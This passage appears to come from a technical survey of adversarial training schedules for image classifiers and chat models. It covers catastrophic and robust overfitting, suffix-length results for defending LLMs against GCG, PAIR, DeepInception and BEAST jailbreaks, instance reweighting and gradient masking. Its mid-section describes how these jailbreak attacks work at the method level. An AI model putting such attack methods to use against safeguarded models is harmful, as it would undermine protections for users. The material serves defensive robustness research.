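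The attack on the toy classifier with weights (2, −1) starts at (0.30, 0.20), moves to (0.20, 0.30), and ends at the worst permitted point, (0.15, 0.35). The value of c is 0.18 at the start, 0.07 after one step and 0 after two. Curriculum adversarial training in its one-step stage would train on (0.20, 0.30), which the classifier still labels correctly. The rule of Wang and colleagues would also stop there with a threshold of 0.10, but would take the second step once the threshold fell below 0.07. Friendly adversarial training would take both steps from the start of training, because the label changes only after the second.

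A more recent method saves computation within each step. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, observe that an image changes little between two steps of an attack, as do the inputs to most of the network's layers. Their attack recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by at least a fraction ρ since the previous step, and otherwise reuses the layer's old output. Reuse would normally block the gradient at that layer, so the method explicitly passes an approximate gradient through it.

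During adversarial training, ρ falls from epoch to epoch:

$$\rho(t)=\rho_0\,\frac{e^{-\lambda t/N}-e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

with ρ₀ = 0.1 and N = 200 epochs. If λ = 2, the threshold is 10% at the start, 2.7% halfway through and 1.0% after 150 epochs. It reaches zero at the end, when the attack is ordinary projected gradient descent again.

Hou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 and recovered as the threshold fell. The drop came after the threshold had started to fall, perhaps because a more robust network's activations change less between steps, so more layers fall below the threshold. With λ = 2, the best clean and robust accuracy nearly matched those of standard adversarial training with under 30% of the computation.

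The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method saves computation, but not that it improves robustness. The time saved may also be less than 70%, because Hou and colleagues measure computation by the share of operations that the attack carries out in full, and a layer whose output the attack reuses still needs a backward multiplication.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The attack that needs the least compute uses a single step throughout training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large single-step perturbations could resist only that attack. Later researchers noticed that this failure can appear suddenly in a run that had been going well, and named it catastrophic overfitting.

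Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method. Within one epoch, the classifier's accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient descent fell from 45% to 0.5%. The classifier still resisted the single-step attack, so the failure did not show up in the training loop.

The following invented case shows how a model can do this. An attacker may change one pixel's brightness by up to 1, up or down. The loss is 0.2 with no change, rises to 3 at a change of 0.4, and falls to 0.1 at a change of 1. The gradient at zero is positive, so the one-step attack increases the brightness by 1, where the loss is low. An attack with steps of 0.2 reaches the peak in two steps. Training on the one-step attack measures the loss only at 1, so it doesn't penalize the peak at 0.4.

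Pan repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step attack directions (1 when they agree) fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer pointed towards the model's failures.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under the ten-step attack lost 69% to 77% of its value. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so it does almost nothing to push the weights back toward the robust average.

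A slightly stronger attack doesn't reliably expose the problem. After the collapse, accuracy against an attack of three small steps rose to 86%, although a ten-step attack defeated the model. Anyone who schedules a weak attack therefore needs to test the model regularly on held-out data with a strong attack of fixed strength.

Pan uses such a check to repair the model. The method trains with a single-step attack and two extra loss terms that keep the outputs on clean and perturbed images close together. If accuracy under the ten-step attack falls too far below its best value, training resets the weights to their running average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and their mean accuracy was 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 0.25 points higher than a multi-step reference with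 about half the computation. The reset failed for plain training with the fast gradient sign method because the running average also drifts in that case.

A large radius can also trigger the collapse, depending on which images receive it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, divided each batch into four groups by the model's confidence in the correct class and doubled the radius for one group at a time, from 8/255 to 16/255 of the brightness range. Training remained stable when the larger radius was applied to images that the model classified confidently. Applying it to the group with the lowest confidence, most of which the model already misclassified, made catastrophic overfitting much more likely.

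A finer experiment with 32 groups halved the radius for only the least confident group. Compared with using the same radius for every image, this raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient descent by 0.47 points. The comparison has an unscheduled control and shows a small gain in final robustness.

Building on this result, Zhao and colleagues give each image a radius between 4/255 and 12/255 according to its confidence rank in the batch. With their settings and a batch of 128, about eight images at each end of the ranking get a smaller or larger radius, and the rest stay at 8/255. Accuracy under a 50-step attack was 59.33%, compared with 55.41% for the earlier single-step method on which they based their analysis. They also changed the target labels and added a loss term, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the radius. Their use of the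 model's confidence resembles self-paced learning, which usually changes the weight of each example rather than the attack.

### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is slower and also affects models trained on multi-step attacks. The model's robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data while it falls on held-out data. The attack still works, but the model has learned to resist it in ways that don't carry over to new examples. Developers usually limit the damage by keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out data.

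A common measure of robust overfitting is the gap in accuracy under attack between the best and the last checkpoint. Under ten steps of projected gradient descent, Zhao and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 60.44% at the best checkpoint and 59.70% at the last, and they interpret this 0.74-point gap as evidence that the method reduces robust overfitting. However, MART, an older multi-step method, had a smaller gap of 0.45 points in the same comparison. Training also ended only ten epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, and robust overfitting typically begins after such a cut.

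Overfitting also affects comparisons of schedules. A run whose attack reaches full strength only near the end has little time to overfit to it. If researchers compare last checkpoints, the schedule may look better only because the constant-strength run trained for too long. Comparing the best checkpoint of each run avoids this.

### How long training suffixes need to be

Among the attack settings for chat models, suffix length has the most detailed theory. Longer suffixes are better at breaking a model, but searching for them takes more memory and time. Fu, Ding and colleagues conclude in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (NeurIPS 2025) that training on suffixes of length on the order of √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length on the order of M.

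Their proof concerns the one-layer linear attention model that Fu and Wang later adopted. The prompt contains N solved examples with d-dimensional inputs. The attacker appends a suffix of M more examples and may move each one's input by up to ε to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Training uses suffixes of M_train examples, and the test uses suffixes of M_test.

Like Fu and Wang, Fu and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the training loss. They assume that ε is of order √d and that both suffix lengths are at most of order N. The error R of the trained model under attack then satisfies

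$$R\;\le\;C_1\,d\;+\;C_2\,d^2/N\;+\;C_3\,N^2\left(\frac{M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^2}\right)^{2}$$

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants, and only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. For a given N, that term stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test. For example, if attackers quadruple their suffixes from 30 to 120 tokens, the training suffixes only need to double in length.

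The bound doesn't determine the initial training length to double from, because the theory doesn't specify the constant k in the rule M_train = k√M_test. Against a suffix of 120 tokens, the required training length is about 11 tokens if k is 1 and 33 if k is 3. If k is 11, the required length is about 120 tokens, so training on shorter suffixes isn't enough.

The guarantee is also loose. The theorem behind the bound includes a term equal to twice the total variance of the inputs, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of only half the total variance. The theorem therefore can't establish that adversarial training produces a better model than this useless one, so the case for short suffixes depends mainly on the experiments.

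Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes, using one fixed length between 5 and 50 tokens in each run. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten answers was harmful. For GCG, the success rate correlated above 0.7 with √(M_test)/M_train on every model, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every experiment, even when the attacker used 120-token suffixes.

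Such a correlation is weak evidence for the square root in particular. It would be positive even if only the training length mattered, because the ratio falls whenever M_train grows. The results for models trained on 20 tokens suggest that the length of the attacker's suffix sometimes matters little. GCG's success rate against Mistral 7B was 8% with a 5-token suffix and 11% with a 120-token suffix. Against Llama 3 8B, it fell from 5% with the shorter suffix to 1% with the longer one.

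The next table gives results for Vicuna 7B under PAIR and DeepInception, two attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception puts the request inside a fixed role-play story.

| Training suffix, tokens | Training time, hours | PAIR success, % | DeepInception success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 84 | 76 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 53 | 39 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 48 | 15 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 42 | 0 |
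| 30 | 16.0 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 18.2 | 44 | 0 |
| 50 | 20.4 | 55 | 0 |

Training on 20-token suffixes instead of 50-token ones cuts training time by about a third. The saving is modest because a suffix ten times as long only doubles the training time. Training on the shortest suffixes lowers PAIR's success rate by 31 points, but the rate shows no steady trend as the suffixes get longer. Longer suffixes strengthen the training attack in a way that PAIR doesn't use.

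A longer training suffix can even make a model less robust to a different suffix attack. BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates, had a success rate of 8% to 13% against Mistral 7B trained on 20-token suffixes and 12% to 22% against the same model trained on 30-token suffixes. Each run used a fixed suffix length, so none of these results shows whether starting with a short suffix and lengthening it would work better than using 20 tokens from the start.

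### Rounds of training across model sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, raised the strength of the attack during training. They turned models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, rating film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

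Each round of adversarial training starts by using GCG to attack the current model on 200 training examples, with a 10-token suffix. The attacked examples join a pool that keeps those from earlier rounds. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest clean. Once the pool holds more than 800, the selection favours recent attacks and those with a high loss. This schedule is a compromise between regenerating every attack each round and reusing a fixed set.

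The number of GCG steps in round r of R is

$$k=8+\frac{r}{R}\,(64-8)$$

Howe and colleagues introduced this ramp because a model in later rounds resists an attack of fixed strength so well that the search finds few new mistakes for training to correct. This is a reason to end with strong attacks, whereas the usual arguments about compute and stability are reasons to start with weak ones.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut this rate from above 90% to below 20%, even though the test attack used 128 GCG steps, twice as many as the strongest training attack. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

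These results don't include a run with a constant number of GCG steps, so they can't show that the ramp helped. The share of attacked examples in the training mix also rose, from 20% in the first round to 80% in the fourth, so even a comparison with constant GCG steps would leave this second schedule in place.

The ramp also complicates the comparison between model sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, although each round cost so much more that they needed more computation in total. To spend similar amounts on each size, Howe and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model 5 rounds, a model with a billion parameters 8, and the smallest model 60. The formula stretches the ramp to fit the length of the run, which gives these attack strengths:

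| Round | GCG steps, 5-round run (largest) | GCG steps, 8-round run | GCG steps, 60-round run (smallest) | Attacked share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 15 | 9 | 20% |
| 3 | 42 | 29 | 11 | 60% |
| 5 | 64 | 43 | 13 | 80% |

By round five, the largest model has trained on 64-step attacks and the smallest only on attacks of up to 13 steps. This difference may explain some of large models' apparent advantage in learning from few examples. Larger models were also often more robust before adversarial training, which preserved their lead without widening it.

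Howe and colleagues then tested the models on attacks that weren't used in training. Training with GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, and the protection was still growing when the runs ended. BEAST appends a suffix, as GCG does, and is the weaker attack in this setting.

Training on a weak attack and testing on a strong one gave much poorer results. When the training suffixes were random tokens, GCG's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited even less. These runs also ramped up the attack, from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts per example, but the extra attempts evidently did not make up for the lack of gradients in the search.

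Howe and colleagues' schedule increased the number of search steps during training but always put the adversarial tokens in the same place. Moving the tokens was an even harder test of the defence. When they were 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they were at the start, no model of any size was reliably robust, though this compute-intensive test was run with only one random seed.

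Howe and colleagues also compared the compute needed for attack and defence. On spam detection, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute. But at every model size, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double the attack compute. Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of adversarial training relative to pretraining, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

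## Self-paced selection and weighting of examples

Most of the schedules above change the attack for every input at once. Training can also temporarily leave out some examples or weight some more heavily than others in the loss. Self-paced learning uses the model's current losses to choose which examples count.

### The original rule

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, developed the method for models with hidden variables. For example, a photograph may carry the label "car" although nobody has marked where the car is, so the model must guess its position while learning what cars look like. Such training easily gets stuck in a poor solution. Starting with easy examples can help, but a curriculum needs someone to rank the examples beforehand, and what a person finds easy may not be easy for the model. Kumar and colleagues let the model do the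 ranking:

$$\min_{\theta,\;v\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_iL_i(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and vᵢ is 1 if training uses the example and 0 if it doesn't. (The original has 1/K in place of λ and a penalty on large weights.) Without the second sum, using no examples would minimize the objective. λ acts as a reward for each example included.

When the weights θ are fixed, the two sums combine into Σvᵢ(Lᵢ − λ). Using example i adds Lᵢ − λ to the total and leaving it out adds nothing, so the total is lowest when training uses exactly the examples whose loss is below λ. The algorithm alternates between choosing examples by this rule and updating the weights on the chosen examples.

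If five examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 3.0, training at λ = 1 uses only the first three, because adding the fourth would raise the objective by 0.6. At λ = 2, training uses the first four.

Kumar and colleagues set the first λ so that it admits more than half of the examples, and multiply it by 1.3 each round. If λ started at 1 and the losses stayed the same, an example with a loss of 1.6 would be admitted after two rounds and one with a loss of 3.0 after five. But losses change during training, and the hope is that learning from easy examples lowers the losses on the hard ones before they are admitted.

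Once λ is above every loss, the second sum is constant and the objective is the ordinary one. The method changes only the path that training takes, and it helps when ordinary training would end at a poor solution. In one experiment, models learned to recognise DNA sequences that bind to a given protein. For one of five proteins, ordinary training got stuck at a test error of 35.4%, while self-paced learning reached 30.8%. For the other four, the two methods differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

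### Postponing hard examples or emphasising them

Self-paced learning favors easy examples, but many adversarial training methods described as self-paced or adaptive give hard examples more weight. The simplest version weights each example in proportion to its loss. The table shows how each rule divides the total weight among the five examples.

| Loss | Self-paced, λ = 1 | Self-paced, λ = 2 | In proportion to loss |
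|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The last example gets nearly half the weight under one rule and none under the other. The better rule depends on why its loss is high. If the example is still too hard for the model, or its label is wrong, postponing it makes sense. Wrong labels are a particular danger with word substitutions such as the swap of "superb" for "terrible". Mislabeled examples produce a high loss, so weighting by loss would train the model most heavily on them.

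The reason to emphasize vulnerable examples is that attackers look for the inputs a model handles worst, so spending most of the training effort on inputs that no attack can change may be wasteful. Image researchers built several methods on this argument.

### Geometry-aware reweighting

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers large enough to fit all their clean training images still made errors on attacked training images after 100 epochs, and that adding parameters helped only a little. They concluded that a network should use its limited capacity mainly on images close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call these images attackable and those far from the boundary guarded. Guarded images become more common as training proceeds, and the researchers attribute robust overfitting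 to this increase.

They don't use the loss to find the attackable images. Adversarial training teaches the model to prevent high losses, so they expect the loss to become a poor guide to which examples matter. Instead, they count the steps κ of projected gradient descent that an image survives before the model misclassifies it. With at most K steps, its weight is

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(b+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

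divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. The offset b is 0 in the main experiments, and K is 10. An image that the model misclassifies before any attack has κ = 0 and a weight of almost 1 before the division. The weight is 0.98 at three steps, 0.50 at five, 0.02 at seven and 0.00005 at ten.

The rule gives almost all the weight to images that fail early. If 100 images in a batch of 128 survive all ten steps and the other 28 fail within three, those 28 receive more than 99.9% of the weight, so the model is effectively training on a batch of 28. All images count equally for the first 60 of 120 epochs, because κ means little before the model has learned much. The new weights apply from then on. Unlike the rule of Kumar and colleagues, this one never returns to the ordinary objective, so it changes the final objective as well as the course of training.

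Zhang and colleagues trained large classifiers on CIFAR-10 using ten-step attacks with a radius of 0.031, about 8/255 of the brightness range. They tested them against projected gradient descent, first with 20 steps and then with five random starts of 40 steps each. At the best checkpoints, reweighting raised accuracy from 51.96% to 57.81% under the first attack and from 51.28% to 55.61% under the second. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 1.17 points. The gains were much larger than the variation among five runs, and attacks of up to 100 steps seemed to have converged.

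Both test attacks, however, maximize the same loss as the training attack. In the appendix, accuracy fell to around 40% when a smaller reweighted network was tested against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly compares the model's scores for the correct class and a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the mismatch between training and test attacks, and noted that accuracy with standard adversarial training fell to a similar level.

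### An attack that rescales the model's outputs

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted label stays the same, but it does change the probabilities and therefore the gradient that an attack follows.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) made this one change to the attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They retrained the geometry-aware classifier on CIFAR-10 and tried multiplying its logits by a range of factors. A factor of 10 worked best against the classifier. The table gives accuracy under the two test attacks, first as originally published and then with the logits multiplied by 10.

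| Training method | 20 steps, published | 20 steps, logits × 10 | 5 × 40 steps, published | 5 × 40 steps, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

These published figures are for last checkpoints, where geometry-aware reweighting beat standard training by 7.0 points under the 20-step attack. When each model faces whichever attack lowers its accuracy most, reweighting keeps 43.27% accuracy and standard training keeps 46.08%, which puts reweighting 2.8 points behind.

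The drop of almost ten points is approximate, because the published and rescaled figures come from separately trained models. Its direction is clear, because Hitaj and colleagues also varied the factor on the same models. The models from standard and friendly adversarial training were weakest at a factor of 1, which is the ordinary attack, while the geometry-aware model was weakest at 10.

Adding steps to the ordinary attack would not have revealed the problem, since even 200 steps with a very small step size barely lowered the geometry-aware model's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues describe this as subtle gradient masking: reweighted training had left the attack with too weak a gradient, and rescaling restored it.

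The direction of the gradient may matter as well, since projected gradient descent uses only its signs. Suppose a classifier gives an image logits of 0.3 for the correct class, 0.2 for a close rival and −0.4 for a third class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability. The probabilities are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, so about 35% of the upward push goes to the third class. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the probabilities to 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0007, so nearly all of the push goes to the rival. The Carlini–Wagner attack also focuses on the closest rival, by leaving the other classes out of its loss.

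Rescaling has the opposite effect on a model with large gaps between its logits. The correct class's probability gets so close to 1 that the gradient almost disappears. This is consistent with the higher accuracy of the other two models at a factor of 10.

### What happens to the easy images

Gradient masking explains why the original tests overestimated robustness. It doesn't explain why the reweighted model was less robust than one trained in the standard way. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, looked for the cause in the logit margin, the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other one. An image is safe from every perturbation of size up to ε if

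$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x)\;\ge\;(C_y+C_{\max})\,\varepsilon$$

where z denotes the logits on the clean image. C_y is the fastest rate at which the correct class's logit can change with the image, and C_max is the highest such rate for any class.

Under standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attacked training images fell into two groups, easy ones with wide margins and hard ones with margins near zero. Under geometry-aware reweighting and similar methods, they formed a single group with margins near zero, because the easy images lost their wide margins while the hard ones gained none.

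This is expected, because an image that survives ten steps gets a weight of 0.00005, so training does almost nothing to keep its margin wide. The image then drifts towards the boundary, where an attack stronger than the training attack can push it across. The count κ eventually reflects this drift, but only after the ten-step training attack succeeds, and small margins can misdirect that attack.

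Small margins alone don't prove that a model is vulnerable, because dividing every logit by 10 would shrink both the margins and the rates C by the same factor. Attack results are stronger evidence. Kanai and colleagues ran the separate components of AutoAttack against several methods that emphasise hard images. Almost all of these methods beat standard adversarial training under projected gradient descent, but did worse under whichever attack was strongest against them.

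A variant in Zhang and colleagues' appendix fits the same explanation. It used 500,000 extra training images and gave weight ω to the usual perturbation and 1 − ω to one found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, so guarded images never dropped out of the loss. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.64%, barely above the 59.53% of the method it was built on.

### Better measures and different losses

Later researchers disagreed about what needed fixing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, blamed the step count. It takes only a few values, and it depends on the route of the attack. In one of their examples, projected gradient descent stalled after 14 steps and never fooled the model in 50, so the image counted as very safe. An attack with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded at the fifteenth step. Their method, MAIL,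 replaces the count with a difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j,\qquad \omega\propto\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

The margin PM is near 1 for an image that the model classifies correctly and confidently, zero on the boundary and negative for a misclassified image. The constant β sets where the weight starts to fall, and γ sets how steeply. The margin is continuous and doesn't depend on how many steps an attack took. But the weights still favour images near the boundary, so easy images can lose their margins.

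*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) similarly bases its weights on how vulnerable each clean image is. It reports that earlier reweighting methods gave no significant robustness against stronger attacks, whether or not the attacker had access to the model, and that its own weights avoid this weakness.

Kanai and colleagues instead changed the loss itself. Every image counts, but those with small margins switch from the usual cross-entropy loss to

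$$\ell_{\text{OVR}}=-z_y+\sum_k\log(1+e^{z_k})$$

This one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it pushes the correct logit up and every other logit down. The researchers compared it with weighted cross-entropy in a simplified problem where gradient descent moves an image's logits directly. Under cross-entropy, the margin eventually grows with the logarithm of the product of the weight and the training time. Giving a hard image ten times the weight therefore adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to its margin. Under the new loss, the margin eventually becomes twice as large as under cross-entropy, whatever the two weights are.

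In a real network, all images share the same weights, so widening one margin may narrow another, and the factor of two need not hold. In experiments, the switch still gave better accuracy under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training, geometry-aware reweighting and MAIL. Kanai and colleagues improved the results further by combining it with TRADES, a standard method that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images.

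### Hard-class-pair reweighting

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, weight pairs of classes instead of whole images. They noticed that attacks with no chosen target still tend to produce a particular wrong class. When they attacked an ordinary classifier, it labelled over 40% of dog photographs as cats. As in the three-logit example, this happens because the gradient pushes hardest towards the wrong class that already has the highest probability.

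Their method measures how close an image is to each class by cos θⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the network's internal representation of the image and the vector for class j in the last layer. The logit is s·cos θⱼ, where s is a fixed length. A factor g then rescales each logit:

$$L_{\text{acc}}=-\log\frac{e^{g_y s\cos\theta_y}}{e^{g_y s\cos\theta_y}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{g_j s\cos\theta_j}},\qquad g_y=1-\cos\theta_y+\beta,\quad g_j=\cos\theta_j+\beta$$

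By default, s is 5 and β is 0.2. In a made-up three-class classifier, a dog photograph has cosines of 0.6 for dog, 0.5 for cat and −0.1 for ship, which give factors of 0.6 for dog, 0.7 for cat and 0.1 for ship. The cat logit keeps 70% of its size and the ship logit only 10%, so training focuses on telling dogs from cats. The method is self-paced because these factors change with the current model, but it doesn't postpone any examples.

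It also treats easy images differently than geometry-aware reweighting does. If another dog photograph has cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the factor for the correct class falls to 0.3, which cuts the correct logit from 4.5 to 1.35. The loss on this easy photograph rises from 0.02 to 0.44, while the loss on the harder one rises only from 0.49 to 0.75. At least in this example, emphasizing hard class pairs doesn't remove easy images from training.

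The full loss adds six times a robustness term, which compares the predicted probabilities f on a clean image x and its perturbed version x′:

$$L_{\text{rob}}=0.2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x')\big)+\sum_j\Big[f_j(x)\log\frac{f_j(x)}{f_j(x')}\Big]^2$$

The first part is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The second part is new and penalises a large change in any one class's probability, so that a perturbation can't easily turn a distant class into a close one.

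Hou, Han and Li trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step projected gradient descent and a radius of 8/255, then measured accuracy under a 20-step attack with and without each new part of their method. Accuracy was 54.58% with neither part, 56.14% with only the class-pair factors, 58.74% with only the new consistency penalty, and 59.56% with both. Most of the gain thus comes from the penalty. Once it is in place, the class-pair factors, which give the method its name, add only 0.82 points.

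They also compared the full method with others on the same kind of network. MART, an older multi-step method, applies its adversarial loss at full weight to every image and gives poorly classified images more weight only in a consistency term.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.70% | 48.62% | 46.90% |
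| MART | 83.08% | 54.87% | 51.23% | 47.87% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 83.14% | 54.85% | 40.73% | 35.90% |
| MAIL | 83.80% | 55.06% | 48.67% | 44.32% |
| Hard-class-pair reweighting | 84.08% | 58.33% | 50.60% | 48.09% |

Every alternative beats standard training by at least eight points under the 20-step attack. Under AutoAttack, geometry-aware reweighting is 11 points worse than standard training, a larger gap than the rescaling attack showed on the bigger network. MAIL uses a better measure and recovers more than eight of those points, but it still scores below standard training, so the unreliable step count was evidently only part of the problem.

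Hard-class-pair reweighting scores best, but its advantage over standard training shrinks from 11.6 points to 1.2. Its 0.2-point lead over MART is smaller than the variation between runs, which reached about half a point. The figure for standard training is also slightly odd, because AutoAttack left it with 46.90% accuracy when a 100-step version of projected gradient descent had already reduced it to 45.73%. Robust accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under the strongest attack, so using the lower figure, the advantage over standard training may be as large as 2.4 points.

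Of the four methods, only the two that can shrink the whole adversarial loss on an easy image do worse than standard training. This agrees with Kanai and colleagues' explanation, but four methods are too few to be conclusive. MART's position relative to standard training is also uncertain, because Kanai and colleagues count it among the methods that do worse under strong attacks.

### Self-paced weighting in language models

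Classical self-paced learning has been applied to language models, but without attacks. In *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned UniXcoder, a language model pretrained on program code, to recognise functions with security flaws. Before each epoch, their method scores every function's difficulty as one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The model trains only on functions that score below a threshold, which changes during training to include harder code.

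Training starts with easy examples because the labels are unreliable. One widely used dataset labels code as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but at least nine entries with that label contain code that hadn't changed at all. Self-paced selection improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, by 2.4%, 3.6% and 2.0% on three datasets. These gains were measured on unperturbed code, so they are not evidence of robustness.

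Within adversarial training, the closest method to self-paced selection is the pool used by Howe and colleagues, which favours recent attacks and high-loss attacks. It emphasises hard examples instead of postponing them. Their results are for the whole training recipe, so we can't tell from them how much this preference contributed.

Some losses for chat models also weight examples without an explicit rule. R2D2's away term fades once the harmful answer becomes unlikely, so a prompt that the model already resists contributes little to it, much as a guarded image does. Xhonneux and colleagues' cut-offs would have a similar effect if applied to each example separately. It is an open question whether these prompts then become easier to attack again, as the easy images did. R2D2's toward term may prevent this, because it keeps rewarding the refusal.

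None of this work on language models compares the rule of Kumar and colleagues, or explicit weights for each example, with equal weighting in adversarial training. Such a test would face a problem that doesn't arise with image classifiers, because a chat model's loss depends on the length and wording of the target answer as well as on how vulnerable the model is to the prompt. If training sums the loss over tokens, a long harmful answer can have a higher loss than a short one even when the model is more vulnerable to its prompt, so a threshold on the loss would partly sort prompts by answer length. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but an unusual phrase in the target can still raise the loss. The 2026 studies of chat models mostly avoid the problem by selecting whole prompts, often by attack success rate.

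## Does ordering or selecting hard prompts help chat models?

Two studies arranged a chat model's safety training by difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) puts easy examples first, while *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) starts with the hardest prompts and stops before the easier half. Each group reports a safer model than random order or random selection produced.

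### Preference optimisation

Kumar, Smith and Yadav use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune chat models. Each training example joins a request x to two answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. In safety training, y⁺ is safe and y⁻ is harmful. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

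Here p_θ is the model being trained, and p_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of it from before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracketed term grows as training shifts probability from the harmful answer to the safe one, relative to the reference model. The constant β, 0.1 in this study, determines how large that shift must be before the loss flattens out.

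At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the safe answer by 5 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 25. The bracket is then 30 and the loss is 0.05. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the pair has little influence on further updates.

### Easy pairs first, in three stages

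To rank the pairs, Kumar, Smith and Yadav let the untrained model answer each request once. A small sentence encoder turns this answer ŷ and the two answers in the pair into vectors e, and the difficulty margin is

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

A high margin means that the model's answer is already closer to the safe answer than to the harmful one, so the pair counts as easy. If the answer to a request about stealing cars has a similarity of 0.3 to the refusal and 0.8 to the harmful instructions, the margin is −0.5. A pair with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a margin of 0.2, so it comes earlier in training. The score takes little compute but is rough, because it depends on a single sampled answer and measures how similar two texts are, not whether either is safe.

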